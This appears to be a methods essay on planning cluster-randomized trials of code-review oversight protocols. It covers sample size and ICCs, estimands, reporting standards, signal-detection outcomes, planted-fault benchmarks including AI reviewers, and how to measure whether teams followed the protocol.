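A permutation test avoids assumptions about how catch rates are distributed. The researchers list every way chance could have divided the teams between the arms, calculate the difference in catch rates for each, and count how many differences are at least as large as the real one. Eight teams can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. If the four teams on the new protocol have the four highest catch rates, only that division and the one that swaps the two groups give a difference this large. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the protocols were equally good) is then 2/70, or 2.9%. With three teams per arm there are only 20 divisions, so even a perfect result gives 2/20, or 10%, and the trial can never reach the 5% level. Campbell and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of four clusters per arm. They also warn against trials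 with one cluster per arm, because such trials cannot separate the effect of the procedure from the difference between the two clusters.

The company can also make the arms more alike before the trial starts. In a paired design, it matches teams with similar past catch rates and randomly gives one of each pair the new protocol. This removes the variation that the pair has in common. But twelve teams make only six pairs, and the threshold for a t-test on six differences is 2.57, so pairing helps only if it removes more than a fifth of the variation. The protocol for a nursing-home trial, *Implementing the theory-based advance care planning ACP+ programme for nursing homes*, notes a suggestion to add two clusters per arm to make up for the loss from pairing. Blocking is less restrictive. The company sorts teams into two or three larger groups, such as departments, and randomly assigns half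 of each group to the new protocol. Campbell and colleagues generally prefer blocking to pairing, partly because good matches are hard to find and the ICC is difficult to estimate from a paired trial.

A baseline round often helps more than adding changes to the trial itself. Before random assignment, every team reviews a set of changes under the old protocol, and the analysis then adjusts each team's later result for its earlier one. Suppose the baseline round also has 50 faulty changes per team, and the teams' underlying catch rates in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.8. The trial then needs about 17 teams per arm instead of 25. Adding those 50 changes to the trial instead would only reduce the number to 22. *Evaluating gain and loss-framed mobile messaging to improve maternal health service uptake* uses a baseline round in this way to plan the size of a trial of phone messages for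 mothers in Ethiopia.

The company with twelve teams can reliably detect improvements of about 21 points or more, and a baseline round lowers that threshold to about 18. To detect a gain of 10 points, the company would have to recruit teams from other companies, or run a crossover trial and accept the risk of carry-over.

### Where to find an ICC

The calculation requires an ICC before the trial has produced any data, so researchers usually take one from earlier trials with similar groups and outcomes. Rutterford and colleagues point to published collections of ICCs. The earlier trial's outcome and method of analysis should closely match those of the planned trial. An ICC adjusted for baseline results is usually lower than an unadjusted one, so a company that uses an adjusted ICC to plan an unadjusted trial will recruit too few teams.

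Hardly any trials of oversight protocols have assigned groups, so there are few ICC estimates to borrow. Estimates from medicine are not an ideal substitute. Campbell and colleagues say that ICCs are often below 0.05, but medical trials often measure outcomes in individual patients, who differ for many reasons unrelated to their clinic. In a code-review trial, the same four people produce all of a team's outcomes, so the ICC could well be higher. One trial that Campbell and colleagues quote assumed an ICC of 0.2 and planned for 60 practices per arm. Poor reporting also makes estimates harder to find. In a random sample of 300 cluster trials published between 2000 and 2008, only 18% reported an ICC.

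A small pilot gives a very imprecise estimate of the ICC. Suppose eight teams review 50 faulty changes each and the estimate is 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.22. The main trial would need 11 teams per arm at the lower end and more than 80 at the upper end. The pilot is still useful for finding out whether teams understand the protocol, but it would be a mistake to put 0.05 into the formula as though it were known.

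Rutterford and colleagues describe several ways to handle uncertainty about the ICC. The simplest is to assume a high value, though that can make the trial larger than necessary. Researchers can also calculate power across a range of plausible ICCs and weight each by how likely it is, which also leads to a larger trial than a single estimate would. Or they can run an internal pilot, re-estimating the ICC from the first part of the main trial and adjusting the number of teams. The internal pilot seems the best fit for oversight trials, provided the company can still find more teams then.

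### An average over cases or over teams?

An estimand is the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. "The effect of private verdicts on the catch rate" could refer to at least two estimands. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, distinguish the average effect over participants, who correspond to cases here, from the average effect over clusters. The two can differ when results depend on cluster size.

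Suppose half of the company's teams are large and review 180 faulty changes each, while the other half are small and review 20. Under the old protocol, both kinds catch 60%. Private verdicts raise this to 75% in large teams, which have more specialists, and to 65% in small ones. The gain is 10 percentage points when averaged over teams, because large and small teams count equally, but 14 when averaged over cases, because large teams review 90% of the faulty changes.

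Both figures are correct. If the company wants to know how many more faults it will catch in total, it needs the average over cases. For advice to team leaders, the average over teams better describes what a leader can expect, although separate figures for large and small teams would be better still.

The choice of analysis determines which average the trial estimates. Calculating one catch rate per team and weighting all teams equally, as in the simple t-test above, gives the average over teams. Weighting every decision equally gives the average over cases, though the standard error still has to account for the grouping of decisions into teams. A mixed-effects model, a widely used kind of regression, gives large teams more weight than small ones, but not in proportion to their cases. With an ICC of 0.05 and the numbers above, a simple mixed-effects model would give an estimated gain of about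 11.4 points, which equals neither average.

The scale of the effect needs the same care, because the odds ratio within each team can differ from the odds ratio for all teams together. Suppose half of the teams catch 40% of faults and half catch 80%, and the new protocol doubles the odds of detection in every team. The rates rise to 57% and 89%. The overall rate rises from 60% to 73%, which multiplies the overall odds by only 1.8. *Development of a consensus extension of the estimands framework* (2025) reports an international survey of experts on what the definition of an estimand in a cluster trial should include. Formal guidance is still to come, but the items identified as important include how to handle events that affect a whole cluster, such as a team breaking up halfway through.

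### The proposed standard for AI trials

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. An oversight trial varies the checking procedure instead of access to AI, but most of the guidelines apply to it as well. They rest on five principles:

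- Construct validity asks whether the outcome measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers should test their scoring on sample work beforehand and apply the same criteria in every arm.
- Internal validity asks whether the assigned condition caused the difference. Researchers should track what participants actually used and compare groups by assignment (intention-to-treat).
- External validity asks where else the result holds. Researchers should define the population and state when others should not extrapolate from the findings.
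- Statistical conclusion validity asks whether the numbers support the claim. Researchers should choose a single main outcome in advance and report the size of the effect with a confidence interval.
- Transparency, repeatability and verification concern whether others can check the work. Researchers should register their plan before collecting data and share data and code.

Kelly and colleagues also ask that reports of clustered trials include the ICC, which would gradually fill the gap in published values. They warn that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times the sample needed for the main comparison. If the company wanted to know whether private verdicts help junior teams more than senior ones, it would need about 100 teams per arm.

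Their most demanding proposal is that researchers use a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, and plan their samples accordingly. This changes 1.96 to 2.81 in the formula, which raises the number of independent decisions per arm from 353 to about 599 and the number of teams per arm from 25 to 42. Over both arms, the trial needs 34 more teams and 136 more reviewers.

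The argument for recruiting the extra teams needed for a 0.5% significance level is that early results in a new field set precedents. Suppose only one in ten proposed protocols works. Among 1,000 trials with 80% power, 80 would detect a real effect. At the 5% level, another 45 would report an effect that doesn't exist, so 36% of the significant results would be false. At the 0.5% level, about 5% would be false. Kelly and colleagues also cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

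The stricter level helps less when proposed protocols are more likely to work. If half of them work, only 6% of significant results are false even at the usual level. If the number of teams is fixed at 25 per arm, the 0.005 threshold also cuts the power from 80% to about 50%, so the company would miss a useful protocol about half of the time. A regulator who intends to impose a protocol on a whole industry has much more reason to accept that risk than a company choosing a cheap protocol that it can easily drop.

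Kelly and colleagues leave some room for a smaller trial. They treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and recommend labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" in place of "significant". They also allow a looser threshold for direct replications. The company could therefore run a trial with 25 teams per arm and report a p-value of 0.02 as suggestive, and another company could repeat the trial. Two such trials need more teams in total than one with 42 per arm, but they would also show whether the protocol works in a second organization.

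Two of their other suggestions need care in a trial of teams. They allow a looser threshold for preregistered samples with more than 1,000 participants per group. Twenty-five teams with 50 cases each make 1,250 decisions per arm, but dividing by the design effect leaves the equivalent of only about 362 independent decisions, so the trial should not qualify. They also recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when a field has no benchmarks, which is a gain of roughly 14 to 19 points if the catch rate is around 60% to 70%. A trial planned this way could meet the 0.005 standard with about 12 to 21 teams per arm, but it would probably fail to detect a gain of 10 points. It is safer to plan for the smallest gain that would justify using the protocol.

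Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that smaller research teams may lack the resources to meet the guidelines' requirements. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research.

### What a report of the trial must include

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the main standard for reporting randomized trials in medicine. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) replaced the 2010 checklist with a 30-item one. They plan to update the specialized extensions to match it and advise researchers to use the existing versions until then. For cluster trials, that means the 2012 extension by Campbell and colleagues. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines, still lists this version.

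Under the extension, the title must identify the trial as cluster-randomized, so that a large number of participants doesn't mislead readers. The report must explain why the researchers randomized clusters and whether their aims concern the clusters, the members or both. It must give the number of clusters, their sizes and the ICC assumed in the sample-size calculation, and indicate how uncertain that ICC is. It must also describe any pairing or blocking and explain how the analysis accounted for clustering.

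The results must cover clusters as well as individuals at each stage. In the code-review trial, the company would report how many teams it assigned to each protocol, how many followed it, how many dropped out and how many were included in each analysis, and the same numbers for the code changes. It would also describe the teams and changes at the start of the trial and give an ICC for each main outcome.

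The 2025 checklist adds requirements for every randomized trial. Researchers must report where to find the statistical analysis plan, whether they will share the data, how they assessed harms, and how participants actually carried out the procedures in each arm. Hopewell and colleagues stress that CONSORT guides reporting and does not measure quality, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item. If the company chose a stepped-wedge or cluster crossover trial, it would follow a separate extension, published in 2018 for the former and 2025 for the latter.

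## What counts as success, and how is the right answer known?

A team can catch every fault by flagging every change, so a trial needs to measure at least two outcomes. The detection rate, called the catch rate above, is the share of faulty changes that a team flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it flags.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, merges the two and misleads when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 code changes are faulty. Teams using protocol A catch 70% of faults and flag 20% of sound changes. Teams using protocol B catch 85% and flag 40%. A third team approves everything without reading it:

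| | Approve everything | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, of 20 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| Sound changes flagged, of 980 | 0 | 196 | 392 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 79.8% | 60.5% |

The team that reads nothing has the highest accuracy, because 98% of the changes are sound.

The detection rate alone is also misleading. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review code for computer chips, half of it faulty. GPT-4.1 detected slightly more of the faulty modules than Claude Haiku 5.5, missing 1.8% compared with 3.5%, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected only 1.8%.

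### More suspicious or more discerning?

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faulty work from sound work from how readily they flag it. Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of AI systems in these terms. The theory assumes that every change looks more or less suspicious to a team, and that the team flags whatever exceeds its threshold. Sound changes vary in how suspicious they look, along a bell curve. Faulty changes follow a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

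d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For protocol A, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.842), or about 1.37. For protocol B, it is 1.036 − (−0.253), or about 1.29.

The criterion measures the threshold for flagging and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is 0.16 for A and −0.39 for B, and a lower value means that teams flag more readily. B therefore makes teams flag more changes without making them better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. If A's teams lowered their threshold until they also flagged 40% of sound changes, they would catch about 87% of faults, slightly more than B's teams do.

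Because the trial assigns teams, researchers should calculate d′ for each team and then compare the arms. If a team catches all ten of its faults, d′ has no finite value, because z of 100% is infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, use a standard correction that replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases, so ten out of ten counts as 95%. If the assumption of equal widths is wrong, a team that only changes its threshold can appear to have become more or less discerning. Researchers can check the assumption by asking teams how confident they are in each verdict.

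### When to prefer B anyway

B can still be the better choice if missed faults are harmful enough. If 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, B prevents 1.5 misses and causes 18 extra false alarms, so it is the better choice when a miss is more than 12 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 2 in 100 are faulty, a miss has to be more than 65 times as harmful.

Suppose a false alarm wastes 30 minutes and a missed fault wastes 600. If 10% of changes are faulty, errors waste 2,340 minutes per 100 changes under A and 1,980 under B. If 2% are faulty, A wastes less time than B, 948 minutes against 1,356. A safety team looking for faults that could expose every customer's data would probably count a miss as far worse than 600 lost minutes, and B would then be better at both fault rates.

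But the safety team should first ask whether A's teams could flag more. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains in its appendix on signal detection how the best threshold depends on the frequency of faults, d′ and the costs of each error. With 10% of changes faulty and the costs above, A's teams would do best at a threshold that catches about 90% of faults and flags about 46% of sound changes. Their errors would then lose about 1,860 minutes, less than B's. B remains attractive if people don't become stricter just because a manager asks them to, and they may well not. Its advantage also depends on colleagues still taking the flags seriously when most of them are false.

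### Time, cost and severity

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes reporting the time a tool saves next to the extra defects that get through, and then calculating how long a defect would have to take to deal with later to cancel out the time saved. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. One group finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but was right 60.0% of the time instead of 84.5%. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to deal with.

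An oversight protocol usually takes longer and lets through fewer faults. Suppose that having four reviewers record their verdicts privately takes each of them ten extra minutes per change and raises the catch rate from 60% to 70%. If one change in ten is faulty, the company spends 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours of labour, to stop one more fault. Managers can all use that figure even if they disagree about the cost of a fault.

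A trial should report a separate detection rate for each grade of severity, because a protocol might catch more typing errors and fewer security holes while the overall rate stays the same. People outside the trial should grade each fault before any team sees it. A weighted score, in which a serious fault counts as, say, ten minor ones, is convenient, but changing the weights can change which protocol scores higher.

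This seems to conflict with Kelly and colleagues' advice to choose a single main outcome. The company could make the detection rate for serious faults the main outcome and set in advance the largest rise in false alarms it would accept. Or it could use the total cost of errors and labour per 100 changes, if it is willing to set the prices in advance. A researcher who wants to know whether a protocol improves people's judgment would choose d′, which is less useful to a manager because it doesn't include costs.

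### Two benchmarks with planted errors

Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know which changes are faulty. In ordinary work nobody knows this, because a fault that every reviewer misses goes unnoticed until it causes damage. Researchers can solve this problem by planting known errors, called seeded faults, in the material. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how to do this, but both test AI reviewers, so their scores do not indicate how well a human team would do.

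*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI peer review systems on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors in each. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement about which measures the researchers had collected.

The pooled result is hard to judge because Litvak did not measure false alarms. Pooling reviewers' comments cannot lower the detection rate, but it also combines their false alarms. The eleven systems on the leaderboard made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many were presumably duplicates, and some may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody knows how many were wrong.

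Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also used clean copies. They made one clean copy and three faulty copies of each of 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Each faulty copy normally had four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one general error. Across the three copies, each kind of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. The total was 357 errors rather than 360 because one paper had too few equations for the mathematical ones. The best detection rates were 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. The strongest systems caught more than half of even the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

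For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly false. This share divides by the number of flags, whereas the false alarm rate defined above divides by the number of sound items. The share can misleadingly rise even when the number of false flags falls. When GPT-5.5 received more detailed instructions for the machine-learning papers, its false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

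### How to plant faults in a trial

A company should start with faults that resemble real ones. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the AI systems found nearly all of them, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as altering it. The software company can do better by taking faults that earlier reviewers missed from its own records and putting them into new changes of similar size.

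Someone then has to check the answer key. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. Mahmud found that six "faulty" modules worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the apparent misses.

Designers must also decide how common to make the faults. Common faults keep the trial short, but people search differently when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. When targets were rare, people were 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report one, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The comparisons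 also involved searching images, which differs from reviewing code in a team.

For protocol A, a moderate shift of 0.5 in the criterion would reduce detection from 70% to 51% and false alarms from 20% to 9%, with d′ unchanged. A trial with many planted faults could therefore greatly overstate the detection rate in ordinary work. Both arms should have the same share of faults, as close to the real share as is practical for the company.

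Teams' beliefs about that share matter too. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of the drafts it was checking contained an error, when 30% did. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them, compared with none when it was given the true rate. People may react less strongly, but both arms should receive the same information. Researchers should also avoid telling teams after each case whether they were right, because Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback made the shift larger.

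Planted faults can also change what people look for. Airports use a system that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with students searching for rare letters. Adding extra displays with a known target helped the students find the rare real targets. But when they searched for both T and O and the extra targets were all one letter, they got no better at finding the other. A company that plants only security holes might therefore train its reviewers to look for security holes rather than other faults. The planted faults should cover the same range of types as real ones.

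Measuring false alarms requires clean material. Mahmud used a faulty and a correct version of each module and showed the reviewer only one at a time. The software company could do the same by giving the faulty version of a change to a random half of the teams in each arm and the clean version to the rest. Faulty and clean material would then be equally long and complex. If a team flags something in a "clean" change, an expert should check it, because the team may have found a real fault that nobody planted.

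Teams should know that some changes may be planted, but not which ones. They should be told this partly so that they can consent to it. An unfamiliar author or an odd date would reveal that a change was planted. Only someone outside the trial should hold the list of planted changes, and teams should not discuss individual changes with each other until everyone has finished.

The company also needs a way to remove the faults. Its release system should block any change on the list of planted faults, even if a team approves it. If a team catches a planted fault and starts a long repair, the keeper of the list may have to step in, following the same rule in both arms of the trial. At the end, the keeper confirms that every planted fault is gone and tells the teams what was planted.

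Researchers must also decide what counts as catching a fault, since a team can reject a faulty change for the wrong reason and leave the developer to fix something harmless. In Mahmud's benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The two scores can also rank reviewers differently. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), an AI judge with a calculator identified slightly more planted faults than one without (318 of 484, against 307) but reached fewer correct verdicts (383 of 447, against 415). A trial should record the verdict and the reason separately.

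### When experts have to decide

Planting faults does not suit every task. A red team attacking a new model finds faults nobody knew about, so experts have to judge afterwards whether they are real. Experts also have to judge the unplanted changes in a code-review trial.

The experts should not know which protocol a team used, because an expert who believes in private verdicts may be more generous to teams that used them. Someone else should put all findings into one format and remove team names and any mention of private verdicts. Researchers can test the blinding by asking the experts to guess which protocol each team used. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

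Experts also have to check work the teams approved. If they check only what the teams flagged, they can measure false alarms but not misses. When faults are rare, experts have to check many approvals to find a few misses. In the first example, A's teams approve 790 of 1,000 changes, and 6 of those 790 are faulty, so a random sample of 200 approvals would typically contain only one or two faulty changes. For some tasks, researchers can instead estimate the number of undiscovered faults from the overlap between independent searches.

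Experts miss faults too. Lijo points out that if they miss the same share in both arms, the measured difference shrinks but does not reverse. If four faults per 100 changes escape in one arm and three in the other, experts who find 80% of them will count 3.2 and 2.4, a difference of 0.8 instead of 1. The bias is harder to predict when experts are better at spotting one kind of fault and the two protocols let through different kinds.

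At least two experts should judge each case independently, and a third can settle disagreements. Researchers should report how far the first two experts' agreement exceeded chance. Suppose two experts each call 10 of 100 changes faulty, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90% of the changes, while two people who each picked ten at random would agree on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44. For comparison, *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 between human annotators and an AI judge that decided whether a review had identified a planted error.

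Experts with the same training can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Zubeldia and colleagues used three AI judges to decide whether a reviewer had found an error. The judges were unanimous in the first round on 93.5% of decisions, but humans checked the decisions for only one paper.

Sometimes no expert can know the answer within the time available. Researchers can then give experts resources that the teams did not have, such as a week instead of an hour, or the ability to run the code. They can also wait for events to reveal the answer, as with a forecast. Or they can give teams questions that a specialist can answer but the teams can't, though this assumes that the protocol works the same way on harder questions.

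The report should include cases that remain unclear. If experts confirm 60 of 100 flags, reject 25 and can't decide on 15, between 60% and 75% of the flags are correct. If one protocol does better however the unclear cases in each arm are resolved, those cases don't affect the conclusion. If every case is unclear, the trial can measure how consistent teams are, but not whether they are right.

### Do planted faults predict real ones?

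Teams might be good at finding planted faults and bad at finding real ones. Mahmud tested AI reviewers on real and artificial bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much larger gap. The F1 score of AI code reviewers, which combines the share of faults they find with the share of their flags that are right, fell by 92% on real code changes alone. The size of the changes explained much of that drop, so it can't all be attributed to the artificial faults.

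Studies of automated software tests give mixed results on whether artificial faults show how many real faults a set of tests will detect. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reports earlier findings that carefully chosen artificial faults indicate this fairly well, while faults planted by hand can make the tests look worse than they are. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study that found only a weak link after accounting for the number of tests.

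Medical studies provide evidence about people, although they compare tests with practice rather than planted faults with real ones. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic. The radiologists had done better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. Chen, James and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set*, found that test scores were still related to performance in real work. Readers with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the others found 7.9.

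A trial that compares two protocols doesn't need the exact detection rate for real faults. If planted faults are easier to find, they are easier for both arms. The comparison still works as long as the planted faults aren't so easy that everyone finds them, and the protocol helps with planted and real faults in a similar way. The second condition could fail. If private verdicts help teams catch one-line slips but hinder them with design flaws that emerge only when several people talk them through, a trial that planted only one-line slips would lead to the wrong choice of protocol.

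Evidence like Chen and colleagues' can't rule out that a new protocol improves detection of planted faults only, even if the teams that find the most planted faults also find the most real ones. The company should therefore also have blinded experts audit a random sample of unplanted changes from both arms, and estimate the protocol's effect separately for planted and real faults. The estimate for real faults will be less precise because there are fewer of them, but if the two estimates clearly conflict, the company would have good reason not to rely on the planted faults.

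## How can a trial tell whether teams followed the protocol?

If the teams with private verdicts catch no more faults than the others in the software company's trial, private verdicts may not help. It may also be that most teams kept discussing each change as soon as they opened it and filled in the verdict form afterwards, so the trial never really tested private verdicts. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from catch rates alone. They also have to measure fidelity, meaning how closely teams followed the protocol, which is one of eight outcomes commonly used to judge how an organization takes up a new procedure.

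| | Teams followed the protocol | Teams did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate rose | The protocol probably helped | Something else probably helped, such as the attention of being in a trial |
| Catch rate did not rise | The protocol probably helps little, if the trial had enough teams | The trial hardly tested the protocol |

In *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) use the term "Type III error" for blaming a procedure when the problem was that people carried it out badly.

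Much of the evidence that fidelity matters comes from programmes for children and teenagers. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) reviewed more than 500 studies of such programmes. In one analysis it cites, mentoring programmes that monitored how staff carried them out had an average effect size of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for those that did not. Nobody assigned the monitoring at random, though, and well-run programmes are more likely to monitor themselves, so fidelity may not explain the whole gap. Another analysis covered 46 drug prevention programmes with an average effect of only 0.02. A statistical projection suggested that the effect would have been 0.24 if staff had run every programme consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other drug prevention services.

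Many researchers never check whether a protocol was followed. Dane and Schneider (1998), in *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention*, found that only 39 of 162 studies had set procedures for documenting fidelity, and only 13 of those took fidelity into account when analysing the programme's effect.

### Five aspects of fidelity

Dane and Schneider distinguished five aspects of fidelity, which the company could apply to private verdicts as follows:

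- Adherence is whether a team carries out the prescribed steps. Each member should record a verdict before the discussion.
- Amount, often called exposure or dose, is how much of the procedure the team carries out. Some teams may record private verdicts only on quiet days.
- Quality is how well they do it. A verdict that names the suspicious line is more useful than one that only says "fine".
- Engagement is whether members take the procedure seriously or treat it as paperwork.
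- Difference from the comparison arm is whether teams on the old protocol really work differently. Durlak and DuPre warn that comparison groups often receive similar services from elsewhere.

Carroll and colleagues treat adherence, which includes the amount, as the measure of fidelity itself, and quality and engagement as influences on how much adherence a team achieves. Bored reviewers, for example, will soon start skipping verdicts. The wording of a protocol also affects adherence. They cite a study in which family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow detailed recommendations as vague ones. "Enter your verdict before anyone comments on the change" is therefore a better instruction than "form an independent view".

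Asking teams whether they followed the protocol is easy but unreliable. *Reconceptualizing Intervention Integrity* (Power, Blom-Hoffman and colleagues, 2005) describes a reading programme whose tutors reported carrying out every component, but observers found that adherence ranged from 46% to 83%, depending on the step. Hospital safety checklists have the same problem, since a ticked box doesn't prove that anyone did the check.

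### Should every team follow the same steps?

A strict adherence score penalizes a team for changing a step, even if the change is an improvement. Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004), in *Complex interventions*, argued that trials should hold a procedure's function constant across sites and let its form vary. In their example, one site could train doctors in a skill through a workshop, and another could train them in a different way. They suspected that excessive standardization was one reason large community trials had so often found weak effects.

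A private verdict is meant to make each reviewer form a judgment before hearing anyone else's. A team could do this by typing into a form, writing on paper or messaging a colleague outside the team. A team that talks first and then fills in the form defeats this purpose, even though the form is complete. Power and colleagues saw something similar in a nutrition programme where lunchtime assistants were supposed to reward children with stickers for eating fruit or vegetables. The assistants gave out stickers in 85% of observed sessions, but gave them as a reward for eating in only 46%.

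The main objection is that a function is much harder to score than a step. Almost any departure can be defended as serving the same purpose, and Hawe and colleagues warned that their argument should not become an excuse for "anything goes". *Figuring out fidelity* (Haynes, Brennan and colleagues, 2016) describes how much work the scoring took in a stepped-wedge trial with six Australian health policy agencies, which could adapt many of the sessions to their needs. The researchers cut more than 50 provisional elements to 20. One element required a senior leader to introduce each session, but leaders often showed their support by joining the discussion instead, so the researchers rewrote it to count either. They also replaced many yes-or-no scores with a four-point scale. Observers never found a satisfactory way to score whether a session was engaging or relevant, so the researchers left those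 judgments to the participants.

Strict adherence may not improve results. *A Partnership Among Local Public Health Agencies, Elementary Schools, and a University* describes a school health programme in which closer adherence to the prescribed process was not associated with better outcomes, and some participants saw the process as inflexible. But facilitators were allowed to depart from their guide when that seemed best, so some low adherence scores may reflect good judgment.

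Private verdicts are easier to check because they leave a record. The company can require all four verdicts before the discussion starts and let teams choose how to record them, as long as each has a reliable timestamp. It should settle the compliance scale in a pilot, because researchers who revise it after seeing the catch rates can redefine compliance until the results look right.

### A fidelity scale for the code reviews

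The company could score each review from its software logs and a recording of the team's meeting:

| | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts entered before discussion | All four | Two or three | One or none |
| Members who spoke about the change | All four | Three | Two or fewer |
| Objections in the private verdicts | Team discussed each one and gave a reason for its decision | Team mentioned them but gave no reason | At least one never came up |

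The last row applies only if somebody objected, so the score should be a percentage of the points available. But a team that talks first, fills in four matching verdicts afterwards and hears from everyone would still score 2 out of 4, or 50%, despite missing the purpose of the protocol. The company should therefore count a review as compliant only if it meets the first row's requirement that all four verdicts come before the discussion. The other rows then measure how well the team used those verdicts.

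A team-level label needs a cut-off as well, such as compliant reviews for at least 80% of changes. Any such figure is partly arbitrary. In a trial of family support in 16 Swiss intensive care units, Albers, Verweij and colleagues (2024, *Firm, yet flexible*) rated five or more contacts with a family, covering all three components of the programme, as high fidelity and two or fewer as low. They acknowledge that such decisions involve subjective reasoning, because researchers often don't know which components make a complex programme work. The company should fix its cut-off in advance and also report results for a stricter and a looser one.

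Logs can miss informal conversations between team members, but four verdicts that arrive within two minutes of each other, or that share an odd phrase, suggest that members talked first. Recording may make teams more careful than usual, so the company should record both arms equally. Managers should not see individual scores during the trial, or teams will learn to produce good logs rather than independent verdicts.

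Two people should independently code a random sample of the recordings. They will hear which protocol a team used and what it decided, but they shouldn't know whether the decision was right, since they might judge a discussion more kindly if they knew it led to the right answer. Researchers can report the coders' agreement as a kappa, as they do for experts who judge faults.

When nearly every team does the same thing, kappa can be low even if coders agree on most reviews. If two coders each find five reviews out of 100 in which somebody stayed silent, but only two of those reviews are the same, they agree on 94% of reviews and kappa is just 0.37. The report should give both figures. The low kappa is still informative, because it means the coders can't reliably identify the few reviews in which somebody stayed silent.

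### Why compliant teams are a misleading comparison

Once the company knows which teams complied, dropping the others from the analysis can make an ineffective protocol look effective. Suppose private verdicts have no effect. In each arm, 60% of teams are careful and catch 70% of faults, while the rest are hurried and catch 50%, so both arms average 62%. If only the careful teams give private verdicts, comparing them with the whole comparison arm shows an apparent benefit of 8 percentage points.

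Ginsburg, Hoben and colleagues (2020), in *Examining fidelity in the INFORM trial*, studied a programme to involve care aides more in formal discussions about residents of Canadian nursing homes. Units that had put more of the programme into practice improved significantly more than the rest, while a more intensive version of the programme did no better than a basic one. The researchers suggest that what participants do may matter more than how intensively a programme is offered. But a unit with a keen manager might also carry out more of the programme and improve for other reasons. The two people who rated the units had also run the workshops, and they rated only 72 of the 106 units.

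The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, is the classic warning against judging a treatment by comparing people who adhered to it with people who didn't. Five-year mortality was 20.0% among men assigned to the drug clofibrate and 20.9% among men assigned to a placebo. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of each group took less than 80% of their pills, so poor adherence might have hidden a real benefit. But survival was also 10.9 percentage points higher among men who took their placebo reliably than among those who didn't. The placebo itself can hardly explain that gap, so the men who took it reliably must have differed from the rest in other ways.

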